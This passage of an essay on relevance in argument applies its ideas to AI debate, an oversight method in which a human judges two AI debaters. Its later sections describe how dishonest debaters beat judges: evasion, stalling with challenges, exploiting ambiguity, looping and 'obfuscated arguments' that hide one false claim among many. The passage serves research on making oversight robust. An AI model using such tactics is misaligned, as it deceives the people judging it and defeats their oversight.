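where the sum runs over every combination of H, E and K being true or false. It is the average amount, in bits, by which finding out whether E is true would reduce the judge's uncertainty about H if the judge already knew K. Leaving out K gives I(H; E), the ordinary mutual information. E is redundant to the extent that I(H; E | K) is smaller than I(H; E). If Alice's answer is initially as likely to be right as wrong, the test result is worth about 0.17 bits by itself and the validity of the step about 0.28. Once the judge knows whether the step is valid, the test is worth 0 bits, so it is completely redundant.

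Ignoring redundancy can lead to large errors. In an example of Lempert's, the odds that a defendant committed a murder are 1:100 until the prosecution finds his thumbprint on the gun. Lempert supposes that this finding is 500 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, so the odds rise to 5:1. The prosecution then finds the print of his index finger. By itself, this print would also have a likelihood ratio of about 500, and a juror who multiplied again would get odds of 2,500:1. But both prints matter only because they show that he handled the gun. After the thumbprint, the second print has a ratio of about 1, so the odds should stay near 5:1. Lempert proposes treating connected items as a single piece of evidence with one likelihood ratio.

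Schum and Martin found that people give too much weight to testimony that repeats earlier testimony. Twenty participants assessed the evidence in a trial that included four pairs of witnesses who said the same thing and seemed about equally credible. When participants judged each piece of testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness roughly the same weight as the first. When they instead estimated the probabilities of the individual steps and the researchers combined these with a formula, the second witness counted for much less. If a judge assesses each claim as a whole, a debater could benefit from repeating a point in different words. Asking the judge about individual steps might reduce this effect, but the participants weren't judging a debate, and the step-by-step method required many more estimates.

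An assertion that is redundant now may become useful later. A second witness against Sacco, Wade, would say only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. If the jury was certain that Pelser had seen Sacco himself, Wade's testimony added nothing, because that already meant someone who looked like Sacco was there. But the less the jury trusted Pelser, the more Wade's testimony mattered. A judge who discards a redundant assertion should be ready to restore it if the assertion that made it redundant is discredited. Lempert suggests that before excluding redundant evidence, a court could require the opposing side to accept the fact it would establish. In AI debate, the judge would ask Bob to concede that the step is valid before telling Alice that her test no longer matters.

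Muñoz (2018), in *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, argues that screening off isn't the only way evidence can become superfluous, because manifestly decisive evidence can also make weaker evidence for the same conclusion pointless. A judge can ignore this distinction when deciding how much time to give an assertion, since hearing it wouldn't change the verdict in either case.

### Assertions that matter only together

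So far, assertions have lost relevance when combined with others, but they can also gain it. For example, the debaters might be arguing about whether a staircase lamp is on without being able to see it. There is a switch at each end of the staircase, and the lamp is on if exactly one switch is up and off otherwise. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other.

Alice asserts that the top switch is up. The probability of this is 0.5 whether the lamp is on or off. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so her assertion is irrelevant. She then asserts that the bottom switch is down, which by itself is irrelevant for the same reason. But together the two assertions prove that the lamp is on. The probability that the top switch is up and the bottom one is down is 0.5 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, so the ratio is infinite.

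A judge who tested each assertion separately would reject both and learn nothing. Conditional mutual information captures the connection, since the second switch's position provides 0 bits alone but 1 bit once the judge knows the first's. Testing assertions in pairs would work for this example but not for one with three switches, where the lamp is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Knowing any two positions leaves the odds unchanged, and the judge can work out whether the lamp is on only after learning the third.

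Real evidence is rarely so extreme, but milder cases are common. The date in the vacation debate had no bearing on Alaska until someone mentioned its warm summers. In Sacco's trial, the prosecution claimed that a bullet from the guard's body came from Sacco's pistol. Schum notes that this claim wasn't very persuasive by itself, because someone else might have fired the pistol. The claim was much stronger when combined with evidence that Sacco fired the pistol during the robbery.

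Evidence about a link often works like this too. A man named Constantino testified that when the shots were fired, several workers including Pelser dived under a workbench. What Pelser did has no bearing by itself on who shot the guard, but if he was under a bench, he couldn't have seen Sacco. In the formula, Pelser's testimony would then be equally likely whether or not Sacco was there, and its ratio would fall to 1. Schum calls such evidence ancillary or indirectly relevant. This sense of "indirect" differs from Walton's, because the evidence bears on the strength of a link instead of forming part of the chain. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane classified 231 of the 395 items of evidence they collected about the case as ancillary. A judge who tested each item's relevance separately could lose much of the evidence about whether the witnesses were reliable.

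An assertion could instead count as relevant if it changes the odds in combination with any others, but twenty assertions can form more than a million combinations, too many for a judge to check. This rule would also make almost anything relevant when combined with the right assertion. For example, trapped air can make ice look cloudy. If someone added that the water level falls whenever trapped air can make ice look cloudy, the remark about cloudiness would settle whether the water level falls. The added claim is absurd, but a judge searching for combinations would have to consider it.

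Requiring the debater to state the link would avoid both problems. Alice could say that the top switch is up and that this will matter once she has established the position of the other switch. The judge would then have one combination to check, and Bob could attack it. Alice would have to plan her argument in advance, which seems reasonable to ask of a debater stronger than the judge. The lamp example also shows a problem with rewarding each assertion by how far it changes the judge's belief, because Alice would earn nothing for the first switch and the whole reward for the second.

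### Where the probabilities come from

The calculations are easy once someone has supplied the numbers, but judges in AI debate will often have no good way to get them. Schum and Kadane faced a similar difficulty with the Sacco and Vanzetti case. A unique event has no statistics, so they based their probabilities on ancillary evidence, such as what a witness was doing at the time. That evidence is helpful, but it doesn't determine a number.

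Small errors in estimating probabilities can greatly change how much evidence seems to prove. In Lempert's heroin example, suppose a juror believes that one non-assailant in 10,000 is an addict when the true figure is one in 1,000. The juror is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point but multiplies the odds of guilt by 20 instead of 2. Debaters have a reason to encourage such mistakes. Alice can make her evidence look strong by persuading the judge that it would almost never occur if she were wrong, without exaggerating how well it fits her answer. The judge may find this hard to check.

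Sometimes even a well-informed judge has no single probability to use. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) describes an observer who sees a coin land heads and wants to know which of two people it belongs to. The first person has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 1 and 3/4, and the second has a fair coin. If the observer doesn't know how the first person chooses between their coins, the probability of heads given that the coin is theirs has no definite value. The likelihood ratio relative to the fair coin is 2 for one of their coins and 1.5 for the other, and the paper calculates the weight of the evidence separately for each possibility. "Alice's answer is wrong" is a vague hypothesis in the same way, because her answer could be wrong for many reasons, and the probability of the evidence depends on the reason.

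Mathematics and physics raise a deeper problem, because a perfect reasoner who knew the laws of physics would already know what happens to the water when the ice melts, so no argument could change their odds. Arguments can be relevant only if the probabilities belong to someone who hasn't worked everything out. But if they are the actual judge's beliefs, the measure rewards judge hacking, as relevance theory's definition would. Lempert avoids this by describing an ideal juror, and he advises against asking real jurors to do the calculations. A workable compromise may be to use the judge's estimates after the opponent has had a chance to criticise them.

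The judge also knows only that a debater asserts E, not that E is true. Lempert observes that the ratio for a fact sets an upper limit on the value of testimony about it. D'Agostini adds a second limit, which depends on how often the speaker would report the fact if it were false. If a debater would assert E just as readily whether or not it was true, the assertion by itself has a ratio of 1. The ratio can be higher if an opponent has the chance to challenge the assertion. Suppose that Bob challenges 90% of Alice's false assertions and 20% of her true ones. A true assertion is then eight times as likely as a false one to go unchallenged. If Alice reports that her step passed the test and Bob doesn't challenge this, the ratio for her final answer is about 2.2, not far below the 2.8 for the test itself. The lack of a challenge is no evidence in consultancy, where there is no opponent, and it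 is only weak evidence in a debate if Bob can't find the flaw.

D'Agostini's limit also means that ten weaker pieces of evidence are worth far more in practice than one strong piece that should equal them in theory. A single piece with a ratio of ten billion should match ten independent pieces with a ratio of 10 each, but people make mistakes and tell lies, and he thinks even a ratio of 100 or 1,000 is often generous for a human report. The ten pieces only add up this way if their errors are independent. Lempert imagines a man accused of stealing a car by four members of a family that is feuding with his own. After the first accusation, the others add little, because all four have the same reason to lie. Four unconnected witnesses, each with a different weakness, such as poor eyesight or a bad memory for faces, would be much more convincing together. Ten assertions from one debater are more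 like the family's accusations, since a debater who is willing to make up one of them is probably willing to make up the rest.

A judge needs much less information to decide whether an assertion is relevant than to decide how much it proves. If M screens off E from H, then E supports H whenever M is more likely if H is true than if it is false, and E is more likely if M is true than if it is false. Neither comparison requires a number. Where the size of the ratio matters, Lempert suggests looking for agreement on upper and lower bounds. Suppose Alice and Bob can agree only that P(M | H) is between 0.6 and 0.9 and that P(M | not H) is between 0.1 and 0.4. If the reliability of the test isn't in dispute, the ratio for the test result is between 1.4 and 4.6. Even a ratio of 1.4 supports Alice's answer, so the judge can accept the result as relevant without settling the numbers. If Alice's reward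 depended on the ratio, though, using 4.6 instead of 1.4 could more than triple it.

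## Testing whether a move can affect the outcome

A judge can also test relevance without probabilities by asking whether an assertion could affect who wins. Some tests check for a path of reasoning from the assertion to the main question. Others track which earlier statement each new one attacks, or which question it helps answer.

### Completing the chain

Walton (1999), in *Dialectical Relevance in Persuasion Dialogue*, proposed a method called argument extrapolation. The judge diagrams the argument, with arrows from premises to conclusions. The judge then reasons forward from the assertion to see where the argument seems to be heading, and backward from the conclusion the speaker has to prove to see what would establish it. The assertion is relevant if the two lines of reasoning meet.

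Walton applies this test to an example from a logic textbook by Irving Copi. During a debate on a housing bill, its supporters argue only that decent housing for everyone is desirable. Reasoning forward from that claim gives a reason to vote for whatever would provide decent housing. Reasoning backward from the conclusion that the bill should pass, the supporters need to show that this bill would provide it, and better than any practical alternative. They never argue that, so the two chains of reasoning don't connect, and Copi calls their speeches irrelevant. Walton recognises the tactic but points out that nobody can be sure in the middle of a debate that a speech is irrelevant, because the speaker may be about to supply the missing step.

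Walton and Macagno describe a software tool, Find Arguments, that searches for such paths. If it can't find a complete path, it looks for partial ones, using premises the audience already accepts. Relying on accepted premises helps keep out absurd links, like the one that made cloudy ice relevant to the water level. But in AI debate the debaters know things the judge doesn't. Suppose Bob answers the passport objection by saying that the office on Market Street opens on Saturdays. A judge who doesn't know that this office issues passports on the spot will find no path, even though Bob's remark settles the point.

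A complete path doesn't prove support either. The method assumes that if one statement supports a second and the second supports a third, then the first supports the third. Reitan (2024) accepts this in *Relevance in Arguments*, even when each step makes the next statement only probable or plausible. The die roll from the previous section is a counterexample, because the diagram would show two good steps towards a conclusion that the roll rules out.

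### Attacks, replies and the status of a claim

Dialogue games are formal rules for who may say what in an argument. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) develops a version in which every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other side. Each reply either surrenders to the earlier move, by conceding or retracting something, or attacks it. Attacks include counterarguments, challenges of the form "Why?", and arguments that answer a challenge, which count as attacks on that challenge.

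Each attacking move, and the initial claim, is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has answered is therefore in, so the judge can start from the latest replies and work back to the initial claim. If that claim is in, the side defending it is currently ahead.

Prakken's strict test says that an attack is relevant if it changes the status of the initial claim. A surrender is relevant if an attack in the same place would have been. His weak test is easier to pass, as a variation on the vacation debate shows. Bob claims that the traveller should go to Bali. Alice makes two objections, and Bob answers them one at a time:

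| Move | Bob's claim afterwards | Strict test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The passport won't arrive in time. | Out | Relevant | Relevant |
| Alice: Every flight is full. | Out | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Bob: An expedited service takes only two weeks. | Out | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Bob: Someone has just cancelled a seat. | In | Relevant | Relevant |

Bob's reply about the expedited service defeats the passport objection, but the flight objection still stands, so his claim is out both before and after he speaks. That makes the reply irrelevant under the strict test. If he had answered in the opposite order, the remark about the seat would have failed the test and the remark about the passport would have passed, because neither reply changes the outcome without the other. If the rules banned strictly irrelevant moves, this exchange couldn't happen, because Alice couldn't raise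 the flights while her passport objection was unanswered.

Prakken combines such a ban with a rule that the turn passes to the other side as soon as a speaker takes the lead. Alice would have to stop after the passport objection and let Bob answer it before she could bring up the flights. Both debaters could still make all their points, but they would need a lot of short turns. Prakken notes that this doesn't suit a parliamentary debate, where speakers can't reply to each other immediately. It would also be a poor fit for the Google DeepMind experiment, because a critic who writes a single critique could make only one objection.

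The weak test relies on what Prakken calls a winning part, a portion of the dialogue that is enough to put one side ahead. It begins with the initial claim and includes every attack on each of the winner's moves in it, along with one successful answer to each of the loser's moves. An attack is weakly relevant if it creates a new winning part for the speaker or removes one of the opponent's. After Alice's two objections, she has two winning parts, since either objection would defeat Bob's claim on its own. Bob's first reply removes one of them, so it is weakly relevant.

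The weak test also permits some redundancy. After answering both objections, Bob could add that the consulate issues emergency passports. This would give him a second way to defeat the passport objection and so create a new winning part. If he had said it while the flight objection still stood, the move would have failed the test, because he had no winning part yet and Alice's only remaining winning part didn't depend on the passport. Alice benefits even more from this redundancy. While she is ahead, each new objection gives her another way to win, and Bob has to defeat all of them to regain the lead.

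### What a change of status proves

Both tests detect some wasted effort. Suppose Bob argued that Bali was affordable because hotels were cheap, then withdrew that argument and now relies on a friend's spare room. If Alice keeps attacking the claim about hotels, her attack fails both tests because Bob's case no longer depends on that claim.

Prakken's definitions of relevance depend only on the structure of a dialogue. His example, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", could pass as relevant if someone offered it in reply to a challenge, and it would stand until the other side attacked it. So the tests don't establish whether a premise supports its conclusion. In AI debate, either the opponent or the judge has to decide that.

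Stalling can also pass the test. Prakken observes that a filibustering player can always challenge the premises of a new argument. An unanswered challenge puts the argument out, so each challenge may change the status of the initial claim and satisfy even the strict test. The dishonest debater in the iceberg exchange, who kept asking what the other side meant, could have used challenges in this way.

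Prakken proves that under either test, the initial claim is in exactly when the premises the players have defended justify it. The proof assumes that nobody has surrendered and that the players have made every counterargument available from what they have said. These conditions are hard to meet, and harder under the strict test, which can forbid some of those counterarguments. The proof also doesn't show that the premises are true, since both sides may have left a false one unchallenged.

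Under the strict rules, a turn ends when the speaker takes the lead, so if a debate stops after a fixed number of turns, the last speaker to attack is ahead. A judge could reasonably use status to decide whether a move was relevant, but not to choose the winner of a debate that stopped because it reached its turn limit.

### How relevance rules affect the result

Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, studied how much the choice of relevance rule affects the outcome. In their model, software agents take turns presenting arguments, and each argument attacks at most one earlier argument. They define three kinds of relevance:

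- **R1:** the move changes the status of the first argument.
- **R2:** the move connects to the first argument, either directly or through other arguments.
- **R3:** the move connects to the argument made just before it.

R1 is close to Prakken's strict test. R2 resembles global relevance and R3 resembles local relevance, although all three are defined only in terms of attacks. Parsons and colleagues also forbid any argument that an earlier argument already attacks, and with this restriction the dialogue always forms a tree rooted at the first argument.

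Every move that satisfies R1 or R3 provably also satisfies R2, but the reverse does not hold. Neither R1 nor R3 implies the other. An attack on something said much earlier can change the outcome, and so satisfy R1 but not R3. An attack on the latest argument satisfies R3 but not R1 if that argument is stronger than the attack, because the outcome then stays the same.

If every move must satisfy R3, the tree has only one branch, in which each argument attacks the one before and the last decides the outcome. This can prevent an agent from using a decisive argument. Suppose Bob can answer the passport objection but not the flight objection. If Alice starts with the passport, Bob mentions the expedited service, and Alice loses because she can't then raise the flight objection, which has nothing to do with his reply. With the same facts, she would have won by starting with the flights.

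Parsons and colleagues call a dialogue topic-complete when no agent has an argument left that attacks anything in the tree. If the rules allow every R2 move and the agents continue until they have no moves left, the dialogue is always topic-complete. The outcome is then predetermined, so anyone who knew everything the agents knew could work it out without holding the dialogue. Alice would eventually raise both objections and win, whichever she raised first. Under R3, agents usually have to stop while they still have arguments to make, and the outcome depends on which arguments they chose to make, a choice Parsons and colleagues call rhetoric.

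R1 leaves less room for rhetoric than R3 but more than R2. It guarantees a topic-complete dialogue under some fairly restrictive conditions. For example, it does so if no argument is stronger than one that attacks it, the agents finish each branch before starting another, and new branches start only where they would change the result.

This is a reason not to require every assertion in an AI debate to respond to the previous one. But allowing every R2 move would bring back the full tree of points and counterpoints, which the 2018 proposal avoids by training debaters to choose their strongest moves. A rule like R3 makes the verdict depend heavily on how well that training worked. The guarantee for R2 also assumes that the agents' knowledge stays fixed and that a formal rule determines which attacks succeed. If a judge mistakenly thinks that Bob has answered the flight objection, Alice can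 lose even after saying everything she knows.

### Questions under discussion

Linguists have a test of relevance that doesn't require one statement to attack another. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) treats conversation as a game in which the speakers keep track of the questions they are trying to answer. Each question corresponds to a set of possible answers, and a statement is relevant if it addresses the question under discussion. People often answer a large question by taking up smaller ones, so a statement can also be relevant if it helps answer a subquestion.

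In the vacation debate, the main question is where to go. One subquestion is whether the traveller can get to Bali, and a smaller one is whether the passport will arrive in time. Once Alice has raised the passport, Bob can answer the smallest question by pointing to the expedited service, which also helps to answer the other two. His praise of the beaches addresses only the main question, so it isn't relevant yet.

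Roberts's account also allows support that isn't a reply to a challenge. If the question is whether a step in a proof is valid, Alice can report that the step passed a test before Bob has objected to it. Parsons and colleagues don't cover such statements, though they mention supporting arguments as a possible extension.

*Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that Roberts's condition makes false predictions about metadiscursives, which are remarks about the conversation itself. "You still haven't answered my objection" doesn't help anyone choose between Alaska and Bali, but a judge would want to hear it. A standard based on questions under discussion would probably need an exception for remarks that help the judge follow the debate.

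### Extra arguments, preparation and changes of subject

The tests disagree most about three things that debaters often do:

| Test | Adding arguments for the same point | Preparing a later point | Changing the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walton's diagram | Passes if each argument leads to the main question | Passes if the judge can find the missing steps | Passes if the new subject leads to the main question |
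| Prakken's strict test and R1 | Fails while the first argument is enough | Fails until the last piece is in place | Passes if it changes the status of the initial claim |
| Prakken's weak test | Passes if it gives the side that is ahead another way to win | Passes if it removes one of several obstacles | Passes if it gives the speaker a new way to win |
| R2 | Passes if each argument attacks something in the tree | Passes if it attacks something in the tree | Passes if it attacks something in the tree |
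| R3 | Fails unless it attacks the last argument | Fails unless it attacks the last argument | Fails |
| Roberts's question | Passes until the debaters settle the question | Passes if it answers a subquestion they have raised | Fails until they settle or drop the question |

Of these tests, the strict one is best at limiting extra arguments, and it doesn't permanently exclude a useful backup. If Alice defeats Bob's reply about the expedited service, the emergency passport becomes relevant because it would now restore his claim. But a judge has to notice when two arguments make the same point in different words, because a debater could rephrase a reply to get around Prakken's rule against giving exactly the same reply to a move twice.

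Changing the subject is harder to rule out because it is sometimes the right thing to do. In Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul objects that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then says that the car's top speed is very high, instead of defending the newspapers. She may have been losing the point she dropped, but if her new argument succeeds, she no longer needs the old one. Her move passes the strict test but fails R3. A judge who cares only about whether the car is safe has no reason to make her defend the newspapers first, but shouldn't give her credit for their reports while Paul's objection is unanswered.

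Other changes of subject alter the main question itself. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's *Trust, relevance, and arguments* describes a hospital meeting about a dying patient who has asked to come off life support. One doctor starts talking about the national debt and whether the country can afford such treatment. Another replies that they should return to what to do for this patient. A diagram could connect the debt to the patient's care, since the country might stop providing treatment it can't afford. Whether that connection makes the remark relevant depends on whether the meeting is meant to decide one patient's care or to set health policy, so the judge needs a precise main question before using any of these tests.

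### When the judge can't see where an argument is going

Walton's method is the hardest for a judge to apply, because the judge has to imagine how an unfinished argument might continue. A courtroom judge can often do this from experience. In AI debate, the missing steps may be the part the judge doesn't understand, and a strong debater may see a line of argument several steps longer than any the judge could find. Roberts's test is easier to apply if the debaters say which subquestion they are answering, but the judge still has to see why answering it would help with the main question.

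The tests based on attacks require no predictions. For R3 the judge only needs to compare a move with the previous one, and for R2 to find what the move attacks. The strict and weak tests also require the judge to decide which attacks succeed and to recalculate the statuses after each move. However, an assertion that doesn't attack anything yet, such as "it is currently February", fails all of these tests. A debater can often solve this by stating the whole argument at once, so the judge doesn't have to guess why the date matters.

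This test doesn't work when a debater needs the opponent to commit to the premises one at a time. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day was in the summer holiday. After the witness says yes to both, the prosecutor asks whether all students are away during the summer holiday. If the prosecutor had announced the purpose at the start, the witness could have prepared a way out. Prakken accepts that his rules exclude this kind of questioning, because every move must identify its target, and he suggests that the rules may be less suitable when inquiry matters more than winning.

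Courts allow some latitude in such cases. Walton describes a lawyer who, faced with an objection to relevance, asks for time to show where the argument is leading. According to Paglieri and Castelfranchi, a judge who lets the lawyer continue, with a warning to get to the point, is only postponing the decision about whether the argument is relevant. They think people rarely need to trust that an argument is relevant to the discussion, because everyone involved usually knows what the discussion is about. They say people more often trust that a premise supports its conclusion. For example, someone who hears that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird will usually accept that Tweety can probably fly, without checking whether Tweety is a penguin. A judge in AI debate is likely to need to trust the debaters on both points, but has less reason to, because each debater gains by winning.

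The judge could instead give an unfinished argument no weight until the debater supplies the link, and discard it if the debater never does. In a cross-examination, the debater could tell the judge the intended conclusion privately and reveal it to the opponent after the questions have been answered. In both cases, the debater should have to disclose the link while the opponent has at least one turn left, since the opponent couldn't challenge a link that appears only in the final speech.

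## How debate protocols keep arguments on the question

Under the tests in the previous section, the judge decides move by move whether an assertion could matter. A protocol can rule out some irrelevant assertions in advance by limiting what the debaters may say next. A team at OpenAI developed rules of this kind in 2019 and 2020. They ran debates about physics puzzles, looked for tricks that let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to prevent those tricks.

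Judges were meant to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Barnes and colleagues found these debates unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater could ignore a question or, as in the iceberg exchange, pretend not to understand it.

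Free text also let the dishonest debater, who often broke the problem down wrongly and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer, choose the framework. An honest debater who only attacked this framework seemed to do worse than one who built their own argument. The team therefore wanted each side to make its own case and attack the other's, with both writing at the same time so that neither gained from going first or last.

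### Rounds, objections and recursion

Under the rules that followed, each round is about one claim and one objection to it:

1. Each debater supports their side with two to four claims. The whole argument, including the point it supports, has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to the other's argument. An objection can target a particular claim or the way the claims fit together, and all of a debater's objections share another 250 characters.
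3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a depth limit, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To support the claim, the dishonest debater says that five of the primes are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are, and the next round is about that claim. The dishonest debater then claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is only one. The judge can settle the debate by checking those few numbers instead of every number up to 20.

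Recursion replaces one question of global relevance with a series of local ones, each bearing on the one before. This makes evasion much less useful, because the last round decides the debate and a debater gains little by returning to their best argument about the main question.

Debaters can concede objections that are true but don't affect their conclusions. If Bob points out a small mistake of this kind in Alice's argument, she can accept the correction and carry on. In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added than without it, so a trivial correction shouldn't count for much.

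The debate rules told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, but Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed. The opponent may then concede a bad objection just because it does little damage and contesting it would be risky.

With recursion, as with any rule that follows a single branch, the debate may also never reach the decisive point. The team didn't settle how to choose the next objection. They cautiously let the dishonest debater choose, so the honest debater had to be able to win on any objection that either side had challenged.

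### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Narrow questions left room for ambiguity. In the primes example, "between 5 and 10" might or might not include 5. If it does, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, but someone who has already counted the primes up to 5 would count 5 twice. If it doesn't, 7 is the only one. The dishonest debater wants to choose a meaning only after seeing which part of the argument comes under attack. The claim about the iceberg's displacement was ambiguous in the same way, since it was true in one sense and relevant only in another.

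Cross-examination forces the debater to choose earlier. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever they make a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since. Each question and each answer can have up to 200 characters. The opponent can ask the same question several times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

In the primes example, the honest debater asks what "between" means and is told it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition the claim about two primes is false, so the honest debater attacks it. If the definition had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the structure of the argument instead. A debater who answers inconsistently gives the opponent contradictory quotations to show the judge, and one who refuses to say whether they accept a claim will have trouble relying on it later.

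In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what a quick judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the team had to improvise other methods. One relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. A reader who commented on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues suggested that a debater should lose if their teammate answered a yes-or-no question differently, but noted that an opponent could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates might well disagree. An inconsistency should therefore count against a debater only if the argument depends on the answer.

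### Stopping loops and fixing the question

By late 2020, the team had found more failures. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe one that arose when the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next topic. A dishonest debater could ask the same question every time they had control, so the debate might never reach a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

Recursion payments are one way to keep a debate on the question. To choose the next topic, a debater must give up a small part of their score. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses the topic, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. A debater who doesn't expect another round to change the judge's mind has no reason to give up points for it.

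Some debates drifted because the main question was unclear. The physics puzzles left some assumptions unstated, so the debaters could end up arguing about what the puzzle meant. The team added a question-definer, a person who ruled on what the wording meant. The question-definer had read similar puzzles but saw neither the debate nor the answer, so they couldn't easily favour a side.

### The meta-debate question

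Recursion leads the debaters to a disputed claim, which doesn't help when every claim is true. Suppose Alice supports a trip to Alaska by claiming that its summers are warm, its summer days are long, and its summer wildlife is spectacular. Bob objects that the traveller is leaving now, in February. If he chooses any of her claims for the next round, he will lose, because they are all true. The weak point is the link between the claims and her answer, and he can't choose that link because it isn't one of the claims.

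The 2019 rules already let debaters object to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano went further by adding a question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" A debater can choose this meta-debate question as the subject of the next round, like any other question. Bob can therefore accept everything Alice has said about Alaskan summers and argue that it is not a reason to go there in February.

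This is a relevance objection because it takes Alice's claims as given. Bob can't win by disputing them, nor Alice by proving them again, so they can only argue about whether the claims support her answer. Bob argues that Alaska's summers would be just as warm if Bali were the better choice for this trip, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. The debate is also over which destination is better, so evidence that supports both equally doesn't help either side.

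Bob has to explain why a set of true claims is misleading, and can bring in the missing fact, which here is the date, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. Alice can then reply that the traveller is only booking in February and will leave in July. A debater who calls an argument irrelevant therefore has to defend that accusation, and can't use it just to dismiss inconvenient evidence.

Under this rule, a round can continue in only one direction, so a debater who disputes one of the claims gives up the chance to dispute the link, and vice versa. Cross-examination helps the debater choose by showing which part of the argument fails under the opponent's chosen meaning. The dispute can also move from one link to another, because Alice's defence of the first link is a new argument with its own meta-debate question. Recursion payments and the depth limit eventually stop this, but the judge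 still has to recognise a bad link in the last round.

It isn't clear how much each rule improved accuracy, because the team had replaced statistical comparisons with quick internal trials. These were good at revealing new tricks but poor at measuring the effect of a single change.

### Obfuscated arguments

One dishonest strategy still worked under all these rules. Beth Barnes played both debaters on a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water squirted equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

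Barnes and Christiano found they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues for it with further subclaims chosen in the same way. Such a subclaim has a likelihood ratio of almost 2, so it is relevant by the standard of the earlier calculations.

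Their example from formal logic shows exactly what goes wrong. Suppose that Alice wants to prove a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

- (1) A is true.
- (2) If A is true, then F is true.

Together, claims (1) and (2) prove F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim (2) is false if A is true, and claim (1) is false if A is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

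If Bob challenges claim (1), Alice picks another statement B, which also has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two more claims:

- (1.1) If B is true, then A is true.
- (1.2) If claim (1.1) is true, then A is true.

If he challenges claim (2) instead, she picks a statement C in the same way:

- (2.1) If C is true, then claim (2) is true.
- (2.2) If claim (2.1) is true, then claim (2) is true.

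Each pair proves the claim above it, and exactly one of the four new claims is false:

| Is A true? | Is the added statement true? | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | (1.1) |
| No | B is false | (1.2) |
| Yes | C is true | (2.1) |
| Yes | C is false | (2.2) |

In the second row, for instance, claim (1.1) is true because B is false. But A is false too, so claim (1.2) goes from something true to something false.

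The four cases are equally likely, so each of the new claims has a 75% chance of being true. If Alice keeps splitting claims, after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, one of which is false, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. Every link is perfect, so Bob can't win with the meta-debate question. He can't win by recursion either, except by luck, because at each step he has to guess which half contains the error.

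Checking the claims individually does little to help the judge, because the argument is built so that one of the 1,024 always fails. If the judge checked 100 of them, the argument would pass about 90% of the time. A sound argument would always pass, so passing has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of soundness. A judge who treated the claims as independent would calculate a 37% chance that all of them were true, when the real chance is zero.

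The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano published two partial arguments for correct answers to physics questions. Each contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of individual claims to favour the honest side. A debater who says that an opponent's argument must contain a mistake somewhere may be right, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

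Sometimes an obfuscated argument is easier to spot. Suppose a debater claims that a certain 617-digit number has no prime factors below some value and none above it. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time, so the opponent can't tell which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. If so, the judge would treat a failure to find a mistake as evidence for the test, but as little evidence for the claims about factors.

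One reader suggested a general approach, which is to start a debate about whether the dishonest argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's reasons may be hard to explain. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to prove it to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checks would be likely to find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument has to be small, or robust enough that a few errors couldn't overturn it.

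### Prover-estimator debate

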